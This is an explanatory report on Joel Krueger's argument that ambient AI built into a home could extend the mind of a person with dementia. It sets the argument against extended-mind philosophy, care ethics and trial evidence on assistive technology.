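# Joel Krueger on AI extenders and affective ecologies in dementia care

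## From Otto's notebook to AI extenders, 1998 to 2021

In *Home as mind* (*Synthese*, 2025), the University of Exeter philosopher Joel Krueger proposes that AI built into the rooms and objects of a home could do cognitive and emotional work for a person with dementia, in such close connection with them that the home would extend their mind. The proposal draws on older philosophical work about thinking and feeling and on a newer idea about AI. It starts from a thought experiment about a man with Alzheimer's disease.

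### Otto and Inga

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the brain can, under some conditions, be literal parts of a person's mind. *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), is its most influential defence. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape through 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that could turn the image as fast as the button does, Clark and Chalmers expect that we would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only remaining difference is that it is outside the skull, but whether that difference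 matters is what is in dispute.

They draw the parity principle from cases like this. Something outside the head is part of a cognitive process if it does what we would unhesitatingly call cognitive inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers use the example of Inga and Otto to argue that beliefs, and not only cognitive processing, can extend beyond the body. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour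 in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers. They add a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, but whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street, so he walks there instead. Any difference in what the two men believe must therefore lie in their notebooks.

For Clark and Chalmers, the information in Otto's notebook counts as part of his beliefs because it meets three conditions. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily. He also automatically endorses what he reads there. Clark and Chalmers consider a fourth condition, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, but they leave its status open, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever having endorsed them.

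They also saw a moral consequence: interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, by Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, retells a real case from earlier work by Drayson and Clark that makes this more plausible. A group of people with Alzheimer's disease in an inner city scored so badly on standard memory tests that their doctors expected to move them into full-time hospital care, yet they continued to live alone and cope. When the doctors visited, they found homes full of improvised aids: open storage cabinets, notes about what to do and when, and name labels on family photographs.

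The case is good evidence that a home can help people cope with daily life even when their test scores predict that they can't. It is weaker evidence for the extended mind thesis, because the labels would have helped just as much if they had only aided a failing memory without being part of it, and moving people away from them would have done just as much harm.

### Integration by degrees

Clark and Chalmers knew that their conditions might let in too much. They asked whether a person's mind might spread across the Internet, and thought it unlikely unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Few people fit that description in 1998, but a fairly ordinary smartphone user does now. Vold and Hernández-Orallo report an objection that philosophers call cognitive bloat, which is that such coarse conditions would make everything a person reads online,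 or the whole of a library they visit, part of their mind. Other critics argue that if the conditions included the finer features of human memory, hardly any outside object could meet them, and even Otto's notebook would fail.

Part of the trouble is that memories in the brain blend with one another and change as new ones arrive, while an entry in a notebook stays as it was. Richard Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, discusses a reply that John Sutton made in 2010. Sutton's complementarity principle is that inner and outer resources can work in quite different ways as long as they contribute together to thinking and acting, so he argued that likeness was the wrong thing to look for. Otto's notebook is useful to him because it is stable and his memory is not. The principle also suits AI better than parity does, since machine learning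 systems process information differently from people and can do more than a brain could manage alone.

Complementarity by itself does not stop the bloat, because many things complement the brain in some way. Heersmink recognises this and does not turn the principle into a test. He instead offers eight dimensions of integration, all matters of degree, to describe how closely a person and an external resource work together.

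| Dimension | What it measures | Otto and his notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Which way information moves between person and resource, and how much of it | Two-way: Otto writes, and later reads |
| Reliability | How dependably the person can get at the information when it matters | High: he carries the notebook everywhere |
| Durability | How lasting the relationship is, from a single use to a permanent bond | Long-lasting |
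| Trust | Whether the person takes the information to be true | High: he wrote it himself |
| Procedural transparency | How little effort and attention it takes to use the resource | High: he consults it automatically |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands what the resource presents | High: the entries are his own |
| Individualization | How far the resource fits one particular user | Very high: others could read it, but only Otto relies on it |
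| Transformation | How far use changes the person's brain or skills, or the resource itself | His routines have formed around it |

Each dimension describes a relationship between a person and a resource, so the same notebook would score poorly if Inga picked it up. The scores also influence one another, because someone who uses a thing often tends to adapt it, and then trusts it more and handles it with less thought. Heersmink sees a clear case of an extended mind when the scores are high on every dimension, and a mere aid to a mind that stays inside the head when they are all low. He accepts a large grey area in between.

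He also refuses to rank the dimensions because he thinks favouring some would lead people to overlook the rest. This is sensible for describing cases, but it makes them hard to compare. Heersmink mentions an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home uses a linked computer to add things the child would like. A networked list carries more information than a paper one but is easier to tamper with, so it gains on one dimension and may lose on another. The framework describes this trade-off well but offers no way to weigh the gain against the loss.

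### From thinking to feeling

Otto's notebook holds facts, and Clark and Chalmers used it to argue about beliefs, which people can have without being conscious of them. They allowed that experiences might depend only on what happens inside a person. Extending their argument to a home that calmed its occupant would also require an account of feeling, which Giovanna Colombetti and Joel Krueger gave in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* (2015).

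Colombetti and Krueger write about affective scaffolding, the support that objects, places and other people give to a person's feelings and moods. People arrange much of this support themselves, often out of habit, as when they put on music to get through a workout or choose a soft sweater to feel safe. Colombetti and Krueger use the term "affective niches" for the resulting couplings between people and their surroundings, which make particular feelings possible.

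Colombetti and Krueger adapt their dimensions from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who treats Otto's notebook as an extreme case of the many ways people engineer their surroundings to help them think. Sterelny asks how much a person trusts a resource, how far the person and the resource have adapted to each other (its individualization or entrenchment), and whether one person uses it or many share it. Colombetti and Krueger note that trust means something different when the resource works on feelings. Otto trusts his notebook to be right about the museum, but someone who plays a certain song after a bad day trusts it only to have a certain effect.

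The handbag is their most telling example. The sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann found that women carried charms, photographs, old theatre tickets, notes from people they loved and small weapons, and that these things brought back memories or gave them confidence. One woman compared being without her bag to having lost a limb. Handbags are highly individualized, but a church can similarly influence the feelings of a whole congregation. Some churches have moved the altar from the far end of the building to the middle of the worshippers, which both responds to their wish for closeness and strengthens it.

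Close integration with a resource is not necessarily good for the user. Colombetti and Krueger also draw on Schull's study of gambling machines, some of which alter their payouts to suit each customer's style of play. One gambler described the machine as an extension of the self, and another said that after a while it was no longer really there. These machines rank very high on entrenchment, which is relevant to AI systems that also adapt to their users.

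All these examples support a weak claim, that the environment supports feeling. The mood changes when the song or the bag is taken away. The strong claim is that the song or the bag can be part of the feeling itself, just as Clark and Chalmers take the notebook to be part of Otto's memory. Colombetti had defended a claim of this sort elsewhere, with Tom Roberts, but here she and Krueger leave the question open. They think the dispute has stalled because each side offers criteria that suit its own intuitions about the mind, and the other side rejects the criteria because it doesn't share those intuitions. Most practical purposes don't require an answer. A designer who wants a room to calm people, for example, needs only the weak claim. Someone who says that a home is literally part of a person's emotional life needs the strong one, and examples of mood changing with surroundings will not establish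 it, because the mood would change if either claim were true.

### AI extenders

In his summary of *Home as Mind*, Krueger uses the term "AI extender" for technology that, unlike a notebook or handbag, does thinking of its own. He takes the term from a chapter by Vold and Hernández-Orallo, which he dates to 2021. But the chapter cites an earlier paper by the two that had already introduced the term, *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold 2019), written for a conference on AI and ethics in Honolulu in January 2019.

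Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element coupled to a person so that it aids or improves their cognition, with the benefit lost when the element is removed. They acknowledge that a person whose own abilities have declined through disuse will be worse off without the extender than before they had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender whose contribution depends directly on AI.

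Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to distinguish cognitive extension from outsourcing and ordinary learning. A person who gives a novel to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the program's output, learns its methods and stops needing it has learned in the ordinary way. An extended translator works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy passages and correcting its mistakes, and may produce a better translation than either could alone. They write A[E] for this last case, a person A extended by E, and A + E for a person and a machine working side by side as a team.

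In the later chapter, Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen, who is 80 and was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease a few years ago. She used to keep labels and other cues around her home. Now she wears augmented-reality glasses that name the objects in front of her, warn her of hazards when she is handling things, tell her where things are, keep her diary, recognise the faces of her family and friends, and guide her when she goes out. This one device has replaced most of the props that the patients in the real case made for themselves. Clinical technology could not yet provide such glasses when the chapter was written, and Vold and Hernández-Orallo present Helen as a glimpse of the future.

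Helen would be lost without her glasses, but she might be equally lost without a good carer or a well-labelled kitchen, so the argument depends on what "coupled" means. Vold and Hernández-Orallo say that many devices assist cognition, but only tight coupling makes an assistant part of the user's mind. They broadly endorse Heersmink's account of coupling, including its dimensions. That account treats coupling as a matter of degree and sets no threshold, yet the claim about what is literally part of Helen's mind depends on it.

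Vold and Hernández-Orallo think that relying on an AI extender is in some important respects more like relying on another person than like using a notebook. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that in a very interdependent couple, one partner's memory might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. Until recently, only another person could recognise a face or follow speech on someone's behalf, but AI can now do both. They see advantages in using a machine. Couples tend to remember things for each other, and when only one person helps, that person is doing mental labour for the other, paid or unpaid. A device needs nothing in return and is less likely than a person to leave.

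The comparison to a helpful companion fits poorly with the 2019 paper, in which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the machine's lack of autonomy crucial. In their view, the person has to control the extender and fit its work into their own, or the two are only collaborating. A helpful companion acts on its own judgment, and the more an AI extender does the same, the harder that condition is to meet. Helen's glasses already select which hazards to report. Krueger's ambient home would go further, learning about its occupant and acting in the background without anyone operating it.

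## Krueger's 2025 argument that a home can extend a mind

Krueger accepts that a notebook may extend Otto's memory. He then argues in five steps, starting with a limitation of the notebook, that a home can also extend a mind.

1. A notebook does no work until its user picks it up.
2. AI extenders can do cognitive work on their own, and can gain new abilities without a person constantly monitoring or training them.
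3. Designers can build AI extenders into things and rooms so thoroughly that the occupant stops noticing them and takes them for granted.
4. AI extenders in that position can adapt to one person's needs, values and preferences, in fine detail and over several timescales, and can do much of the adapting themselves.
5. Ambient AI extenders therefore allow richer and more durable integration with a person than a notebook does.

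Krueger calls the fading away in step 3 "ambiance" and the places that result ambient smart environments. Networked sensors and devices do the learning and the acting. As a simple example of the acting, White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, describe a car key that unlocks the car when its owner walks up. Their example of the learning is more ambitious. They imagine a bathroom that tracks gum health through the toothbrush, weight through scales under the floor and signs of glaucoma through the mirror, and a system that finds patterns in the data that the occupant never could.

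As an example of the several timescales in step 4, a home might soften the lights within a minute of its occupant becoming agitated, learn over some weeks when she usually sleeps, and take on more of the remembering over the years as her own memory fails.

In his May 2025 summary, Krueger calls artificial consciousness very unlikely, and he thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is also unlikely. His argument depends on neither, because a home can learn what music settles someone without being conscious or good at anything else.

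Step 5 is only a comparison. To infer that a home is part of the mind because it is more integrated than a notebook, we must also assume that the notebook is integrated enough, which Clark and Chalmers would grant. Anything that beat the notebook on every dimension would then qualify too. So it matters whether the learning in steps 2 and 4 can fit a home to one person, and whether the home beats the notebook on every dimension.

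### What "self-supervised learning" can and cannot do

Krueger describes the learning as "self-supervised", meaning that it happens without constant monitoring or training by human users. In machine learning, the term refers more narrowly to training a model on targets that come from the data itself. For example, an engineer might hide a word in a sentence, or the next hour of readings from a motion sensor, and train the model to predict the hidden part. Nobody has to label the data by hand, although people still choose the data and decide what to use the model for.

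Training of this kind does not by itself fit a home to its occupant. A model trained on sensor records from ten thousand households can predict what people generally do. Further training on one woman's records would make its predictions fit her better, but predicting what she will do is different from deciding how to help her. Suppose she gets up at three most nights and goes to the kitchen. The model may come to expect this, but whether the home should light the hallway, play something soothing or wake her husband depends on what she wants and what is safe. The next hour of sensor readings does not include that information.

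Researchers who design such homes have encountered the same gap. Chang et al., in *Human-Centered AI for Dementia Care*, cite work suggesting that recognising a person's activities may not be enough, and that a home that detects a missed meal should also remind the person to eat. To personalise the reminders, they favour reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. Chang, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Home Care Environment for Dementia Care*, include a reinforcement learning module in their design for people with early dementia. It adapts prompts about eating and drinking to the user's behaviour and the situation. The prompts escalate through three stages that the team developed with care professionals.

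Step 4 still holds after this correction, since it works with any method of learning. But the phrase "on their own" obscures the human work involved, because the system in the Dutch design can adapt by itself only because people had already decided what it was for. Regular meals are a fairly clear goal. Krueger also wants ambient extenders to optimize themselves for a person's values, and it is much harder to say what the reward for that should be.

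### The notebook and the home compared

Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration can be used to check step 5. The table applies them to Otto's notebook and to an ambient home, on the generous assumption that the home's sensors and learning work well.

| Dimension | Otto's notebook | Ambient home | Closer integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Otto writes, and later reads | Continuous and far greater in volume, but the occupant may do nothing deliberate | Home, unless the flow requires deliberate action |
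| Reliability | Goes wherever Otto goes and needs no power | Always at hand indoors, mostly absent outdoors, and dependent on power and networks | Home indoors, notebook elsewhere |
| Durability | Lasts while Otto can still write, read and remember to look | May keep working after those abilities fade, but a move breaks the bond | Probably the home, until a move |
| Trust | Otto wrote the entries himself | The occupant may not know that there is anything to trust | Notebook |
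| Procedural transparency | Automatic after much practice | Nothing to operate | Home |
| Informational transparency | Otto reads his own words | The occupant cannot see what the system has inferred or why it acts | Notebook |
| Individualization | Made by Otto for Otto | Fits itself to the occupant and keeps adjusting | Home, if the learning succeeds |
| Transformation | Otto's routines change, and the notebook changes when he writes in it | Occupant and home both change continually | Home |

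The home's higher score on information flow can be challenged. Heersmink holds that information flows through such a system only when the person performs epistemic actions, which make a mental task easier by changing what the person has to work with. His example of the closest kind of flow is writing an essay, because each sentence on the page prompts the next. A home that slows its lighting when the occupant's heart races, and whose lighting then slows the heart, has an equally tight loop, but the occupant isn't doing anything in it, at least not on purpose. So either the home scores very low on this dimension or the dimension needs a broader definition than Heersmink's.

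Krueger's claim about durability is stronger than it first looks. To use a notebook, a person with Alzheimer's disease has to remember that it exists, find the page and understand the entry. An ambient home requires none of this, so it could go on helping after Otto would have stopped using his notebook. Its weakness is that it can't be moved. Heersmink imagines a compass that works perfectly but weighs fifty kilograms, which would make it useless to a hiker, and a home has the same problem. Some of its data could be transferred, however. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) describes how the history and personal baselines from home monitoring could go with someone into institutional care, so that the new staff would know, for example, how she normally sleeps. But she would still be in a strange room, and the records would be more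 useful to the staff than to her.

The home's low score on trust would be excusable if the occupant could judge what the home contributes, but someone with dementia who has stopped noticing the system cannot. This possible defence draws on *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which identifies automatic endorsement, the readiness to accept whatever the resource supplies, as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. The paper prefers the idea of AI extenders to the older conditions because it does not require such endorsement.

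The two kinds of transparency cause the most trouble for step 5. They go together in the notebook but conflict in the ambient home, because the less the occupant notices the system, the less chance she has of seeing how it works. Heersmink remarks that most people can read a weathervane, because they understand how the wind moves it, while a voltmeter is harder. Lights that turn amber because a model has predicted distress are harder still, and the occupant may not realise that they respond to her at all. No ranking settles which kind of transparency matters more. The home is more closely integrated than the notebook in several respects but not in all, so we can't assume that it shares whatever status the notebook has.

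### Utto's home

White and colleagues, including Andy Clark, who helped make the original notebook argument, reach a similar difficulty in a different way. Their test case is Utto, who works from home and is so anxious that his sleep and diet are suffering. Wearable devices and sensors around the house collect data about his body, behaviour and surroundings, which the system uses to model what causes what in his life. It learns when he tends to procrastinate and tracks his blood glucose so that it can move tasks away from dips in his energy. It also holds back emails that can wait, takes over bills and grocery budgets, and makes frivolous online spending less convenient. When he is under the most strain, it changes the rhythm and colour of the lights to influence his mood. At other times it deliberately disrupts habits, such as social withdrawal, that can entrench depression.

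One obstacle to saying that Utto's home extends his mind is a definition Chalmers published in 2019, under which outside things can be part of a person's mind in virtue of the person's sensorimotor interaction with them, which roughly means perceiving them and acting on them. Otto does this when he turns the pages of his notebook and reads, but Utto's home is meant to spare him from doing anything of the kind. White and colleagues explain that Chalmers added the clause to pick out the controversial cases, since even critics of the extended mind tend to accept that a silicon implant could be part of someone's mind. They report that Chalmers and Clark now find the clause too strong, and they suggest a looser reading, on which thinking can extend beyond the point where perception and action begin without having to pass through them. Their account of why Chalmers added the clause is fair, but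 the looser reading removes the feature that most plainly made the notebook's contribution something Otto did.

The home also fits poorly with "trust and glue", the conditions of ready acceptance and constant access that Otto's notebook met. Engineers often equate trusting a machine with being able to predict it, and Utto may well come to trust the system with routine emails. But a system that sometimes unsettles his habits has to be somewhat unpredictable. White and colleagues compare it to a well-meaning friend whom Otto allows to slip surprises into his notebook. They worry less about surprises than about a home that predictably gives Utto what he wants in the moment and so undermines what he wants for his life. The glue is also limited, because Utto has constant access to the system only at home, though smart glasses might carry a reduced version of it elsewhere.

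It is also hard to name the mental function that the home extends. Otto's notebook stands in for his memory, whereas Utto's home affects his mood, finances, attention and sleep all at once and mostly unseen. White and colleagues call the overall picture "somewhat unclear".

They respond by adopting a different theory of the mind, active inference. On this account, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to keep its errors small over the long run. It can revise the prediction, act to get different evidence, or arrange the surroundings to make them more predictable. Someone who hears a crash downstairs may assume it was the wind and still go and check. Feelings are part of the same process, since they reflect whether the errors are shrinking faster or more slowly than expected. The theory therefore suits Krueger's interest in emotion better than one based on stored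 facts.

The bodily side of this is allostasis, the way the body adapts to a demand, often ahead of time, to keep its internal conditions within safe limits. Breathing, for example, quickens under threat and then settles. If the body never settles, the continued effort damages the immune, hormonal and cardiovascular systems. White and colleagues count the control of allostasis as cognitive because it takes prediction and planning, and Utto's home does some of both when it predicts a bad week and lightens it. They therefore describe the home as extended allostatic control. On this view, the mind's boundary shifts as a person draws on different resources, as when a reader in a library moves from a computer to a book and then to a pencil.

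Critics of the extended mind, notably Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, object that a thing can affect thinking without being part of it, just as a fire alarm makes people leave a building without being part of their leaving. White and colleagues reply that thinking is a process like a river, made up of events at many speeds, and that the line between causing a process and being part of it is much less clear than the same line for a marble statue. They still don't count every influence as part of thinking. Clark had considered whether rain drumming on an office window, which helped a writer to concentrate, was part of the writer's thinking. He decided that it was not, because nothing selected and maintained the rain for that purpose, a condition that the lights in Utto's wall do meet.

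But it matters who selects the resource. Active inference explains the use of a calculator by saying that the brain estimates which resource will best reduce its uncertainty and uses it. The home's software, not Utto's brain, selects the lights, using a model he cannot inspect. He could reply that he chose the system, much as people arrange a kitchen to suit themselves, but this reply is weaker for someone with dementia whose daughter had the system installed.

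The shifting boundary also fails where people would want to rely on it. White and colleagues say that when it matters where a person ends, as in a case of assault, one can fall back on whichever sensible conditions suit the legal or moral question. If those are the conditions that the home met so poorly, then a vandal who cuts its power has probably damaged the occupant's property and endangered her without attacking part of her mind.

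### Part of the mind, or a support for it

Krueger's wording leans towards the strong claim. He equates home and mind in his title and says in his abstract that AI extenders extend minds. He also adopts the term "AI extender" from Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who attached the strong claim to it. They allow that some ambient technology might qualify, but their example is a single device, the Persuasive Mirror, which they place beyond smart homes and buildings. If the strong claim fails, nothing in the home counts as an extender by their definition, only as an assistant.

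Krueger's practical case does not depend on the claim that a home can extend a mind. He hopes that ambient AI will help people with dementia live at home for longer, in ways that respect what they value. To do this, reminders and calming lamps need only support the occupant, as in the affective scaffolding that he and Colombetti described.

*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) takes an intermediate position, treating AI extenders as part of distributed cognitive processes, not just as outside support. Researchers who study distributed cognition examine how people and equipment accomplish a task together, as when a team of navigators brings a ship into harbour. They can describe the whole arrangement without deciding whose mind includes the chart. A study of an ambient home could treat the occupant, the software and a visiting nurse in the same way.

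The strong claim would make most difference to how others judge the person's abilities. Vold and Hernández-Orallo discuss Dana, an invented woman with a learning disability who makes good complex decisions when she can draw a Venn diagram and poor ones when she can't. Counting only her brain would give the diagram part of the credit for the good decisions, but if the diagram is part of her thinking, she is simply good at making them. By the same reasoning, a woman who relies on her home for much of her remembering would count as someone who remembers. But people can get most of this benefit without the strong claim, just as drivers can take eyesight tests in their glasses without anyone arguing that the glasses are part of the eye.

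Treating the home as part of its occupant's mind would also have a drawback. Otto's twin, whose notebook gave the wrong street, had a false belief about the museum. If the home is part of its occupant's mind in the same sense, then when it wrongly indicates that she has taken her tablets, the mistake is hers. On the weaker view, her mind is sound enough for the purpose and the reminder is faulty. This description is more natural, and it leaves the maker of the system with some responsibility for the error.

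## What the home would do for a person with dementia

Krueger expects ambient AI extenders to work together on safety and wellbeing, on environmental control and comfort, and on cognitive, emotional and social support. He says much of the technology already exists and is improving quickly. For each function, sensors record something, software draws a conclusion from it, and the home responds. The table gives an example of each.

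| Function | Sensors record | Software infers | The home responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and wellbeing | Walking speed, stride and balance | Her risk of falling is rising | Lights her way to the bathroom and alerts a relative |
| Environmental control and comfort | Temperature, humidity, which rooms are in use | The bedroom is too cold to sleep in | Turns up the heating |
| Cognitive support | Movement in the kitchen, the fridge door | She has probably missed lunch | Reminds her to eat and talks her through making a sandwich |
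| Emotional support | Pacing, tone of voice, heart rate | She is distressed | Plays familiar music |
| Social support | Visits, phone calls, conversation | She has spoken to nobody for two days | Offers to ring her sister |

Many of the systems in use or on trial in 2026 stop before the last column and hand over to a person. Sense4Safety, from the University of Pennsylvania's nursing school, estimates the risk of falls from the way someone walks. Its depth sensors record a silhouette instead of a picture. According to Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia*, researchers installed it for a year in the homes of 75 people aged 65 and over with mild cognitive impairment, and its assessments agreed closely with those of a clinician who visited every three months. This shows that the software can measure walking, but not that it prevents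 falls. People would still have to carry out the remedies the team has in mind, such as tailored exercises or fixing a loose rug.

Home sensors in social care work in much the same way. Staff and families interviewed for *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* said the sensors helped them notice long periods without movement, unsafe wandering outdoors and rooms that had become too cold, so that someone could step in. One man with rapidly worsening dementia refused all home care, and his daughter credited the sensors with letting him go on living alone. Keeping the home comfortable is probably the easiest task to do without anyone stepping in, since self-adjusting heating is an ordinary consumer product.

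Some of what Helen's imaginary glasses did for her is now possible. *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia* (Elton, 2026) describes CrossSense, AI glasses that identify objects and guide people through daily activities. Amical makes a screen-free phone with an AI companion and is lending it free to UK researchers who study people with dementia (Dementia Researcher, *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research*, 2026). But the kind of emotional support that interests Krueger most, in which the house itself detects distress and eases it, is still largely a proposal.

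### An evening at dusk

Heersmink (2022), in *Preserving Narrative Identity for Dementia Patients*, speculated about such a system. Sensors in the bed, clothes, fridge and elsewhere would build up a profile of the person's habits. When the person's behaviour suggested low mood, the system would play music, show photographs of good times or play a recording of a relative's voice. It would learn from the person's reactions what worked best and when.

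Joan, an example invented for this report, is 82 and has moderate Alzheimer's disease. As it gets dark on November afternoons, she starts to pace between the window and the front door and says she has to collect her children from school. Motion sensors record the pacing, a wristband records a faster pulse and a microphone picks up her repeated questions. The software compares these readings with those from her calmer afternoons and classifies her as probably agitated. It brightens the lamps, closes the curtains and plays a song from her twenties. If she is still pacing after half an hour, it calls her son.

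Suppose the software tries the song on ten evenings and Joan settles within half an hour on seven of them. If she would have settled on six of the ten anyway, the song has added very little, and ten evenings are far too few to show whether it helped. To find out, the software would have to do nothing on some evenings when she is upset, which her son may not accept. By the time it has enough data, her illness may have changed what helps.

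The pacing alone also doesn't show its cause. Joan may be in pain, or need the toilet, or really believe that her children are waiting in the cold. A visitor could ask her about the children, but if the software counts every evening on which the pacing stops as a success, it will score a song that distracts her from a full bladder as highly as one that comforts her.

### Photographs, life stories and identity

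In Heersmink's view, the song and the photographs would matter for more than Joan's mood. He follows the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who holds that a person's story of their own life makes them who they are. The story has to run in order and be broadly true, and the person has to be able to put at least some of it into words. It is made from autobiographical memory, which includes events the person can relive and plain facts, such as having finished school.

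Alzheimer's disease destroys this material in a rough order. People first lose the ability to form new memories of events, then older memories, and eventually the facts as well. Heersmink cites research that linked people's falling wellbeing to this loss of memory and identity rather than to their general cognitive decline.

Heersmink argues that a memory can be partly in a photograph, whereas the usual view is that the photograph only prompts a memory the brain has stored whole. Traces in the brain fade and change, so a person may remember a wedding by combining a vague sense of the day with the faces and the dress in a picture. If such memories make up someone's identity, part of that identity is also outside the brain, and clearing out the house damages it. Heersmink concludes that people with dementia should stay at home for as long as possible, and should be able to rebuild their collection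 of meaningful objects if they have to move.

The evidence he collects is encouraging, at least for the low-tech versions. A meta-analysis of life story books, which arrange photographs, tickets, letters and written memories in order, found consistent improvements in autobiographical memory, mood and wellbeing. Mary, an 80-year-old with moderate dementia, made one from her wedding album, invitation and telegrams. She recalled so much about her husband, who had died early in their marriage, that her sister found it hard to believe. In Denmark, people with dementia retrieved more specific and detailed memories when researchers took them into a replica of a 1950s flat. None of the objects in the flat were theirs, and Heersmink reasons that their own belongings would probably work even better.

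Like the labels in the inner-city homes, these objects could help people remember without being part of the memory. Heersmink also accepts that once the trace in the brain has gone, Joan can learn from a photograph that she was married in a certain church, but the photograph can't help her recall the day. It is then hard to say how remembering differs from being told.

An ambient system would choose what to show from the album and when, and it could compile the life story itself from relatives' accounts and old social media profiles. Heersmink reports that making a life story book together improved the relationship between the person and the carer, and they would lose that shared activity if software assembled the book for them. The software may also get the story wrong, or tell the family's version of it, and Joan may be unable to correct it. On Schechtman's account, a badly false narrative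 can't constitute someone's identity.

A home designed around a person's past has another weakness, because people change. Joan may have loved opera for fifty years and now find it unbearable. A system that relies only on her biography would keep playing it.

### Shaping the room instead of overriding the choice

Krueger's ethical case depends on the values that people with dementia still form. He takes the idea of non-dominating care from the philosopher Matilda Carter (2022), who builds on Philip Pettit's account of domination. On that account, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices with impunity and without tracking the other's interests. Carter argues that care can avoid domination, though some philosophers have concluded otherwise because carers interfere all the time. She thinks interference can be acceptable if it reliably tracks interests that come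 from the person's own values, and if someone holds the carer to account.

Carter's example is Barry, a retired teacher whose brother finds him unshaven, in dirty clothes, with expired food in the fridge and the gas on. Barry explains that his job has been tiring lately. A carer who washed him, shopped and cooked for him and took over the house would keep him clean, fed and safe, but one who works fast, or does things while he is out, leaves him little chance to object. He would also lose abilities sooner because he wasn't using them, including the ability to judge whether the carer is any good. Carter therefore wants carers to try indirect means first, such as putting his clean clothes where he will see them or leaving a note by the cooker. They can also work with what he believes, for instance by ringing a bell for the end of class when it is time to eat. Carter reserves direct intervention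 for needs that Barry can't meet even with this help.

Much of what Krueger describes looks like Carter's indirect care done by machine. The lamps might brighten before dusk and calm Joan without anyone holding her by the arm or telling her that her children are in their fifties. The adaptive home also addresses the opera problem, because it can adjust to what she responds to now. And it doesn't rush her, which removes one of the ways carers silence people without meaning to.

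But Carter's distinction between kinds of smart technology is awkward for Krueger. On Carter's view, a fridge that orders Barry's food intervenes as directly as a carer who buys it for him. Carter favours technology that works like a prosthesis, responding to Barry's will without replacing it. Krueger values AI extenders partly because they do cognitive work on their own, but the more of it they do, the more they resemble the fridge. A prompt to eat would pass Carter's test, and perhaps the lamps would too, but a home that quietly took over Joan's shopping, bills and appointments would not, unless she could no longer do these things even with help.

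Part of what is wrong with the hasty carer is that Barry can't object. Joan can't object to a system she hasn't noticed either, even if it influences her only indirectly. Carter's reasoning therefore supports a home that makes some of its actions obvious and gives Joan an easy way to undo them, even if that makes it less seamless than Krueger wants.

The home would also have to interpret what people say and do. Barry's remark about his job may be a delusion, a sign that he feels overwhelmed or a clumsy way of saying that his day has become hard to manage, and the right response differs in each case. *How do Persons With Dementia Suffer?* argues that carers can know that someone is suffering even when the person says "I'm doing fine", but that this knowledge comes from the work of caregiving, in which the carer perceives and supports the other person's mind. Software might well detect distress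 that Joan denies, but it is much less clear that it could tell what the distress was about. Modern language models would be more likely to manage this than motion sensors, because they could at least ask her.

Carers and software are more evenly matched on accountability. Carter suggests that a carer who needlessly disrupts someone's agency should have to explain it to a superior or take more training. Neither remedy makes sense for software, so the people who install, sell and configure it would have to answer for it. But software can keep a full record of what it did and when, and there is usually no such record for a carer working unobserved. The argument from carers to software therefore holds for simple, visible and reversible changes to a room, but it gets weaker as the home makes more decisions.

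### What trials have found

There is little direct evidence for Krueger's hope that ambient AI extenders will support independent living and perhaps delay the move to assisted care. In *Digital assistive technologies for community-dwelling people with dementia*, Neal, Craven and colleagues (2025) examined 112 systematic reviews for INTERDEM, a European research network, none of which covered applications of AI. They ran their searches in 2024, and reviews lag behind the studies they cover, so they would have missed recent AI trials. For older technology, they found little research on how it affected the delivery of care, minimal evidence of effectiveness and no indication that it was cost-effective. Only four of the 35 reviews on effectiveness covered smart homes and sensors.

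The best test of whether technology delays the move into care is ATTILA, an English randomised trial reported by Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*. Between 2013 and 2016 it enrolled 495 people who had dementia or signs of it and were due an assessment of their needs. One group then received all the devices that seemed appropriate, while the other received at most smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

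After adjustment for how well people managed daily tasks at the start, those with the full package entered care at a 16% lower rate than the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 12% higher, so chance could easily account for the difference, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The team designed it to detect a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of people entering care, which they equated with an average of 55 more days at home, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected.

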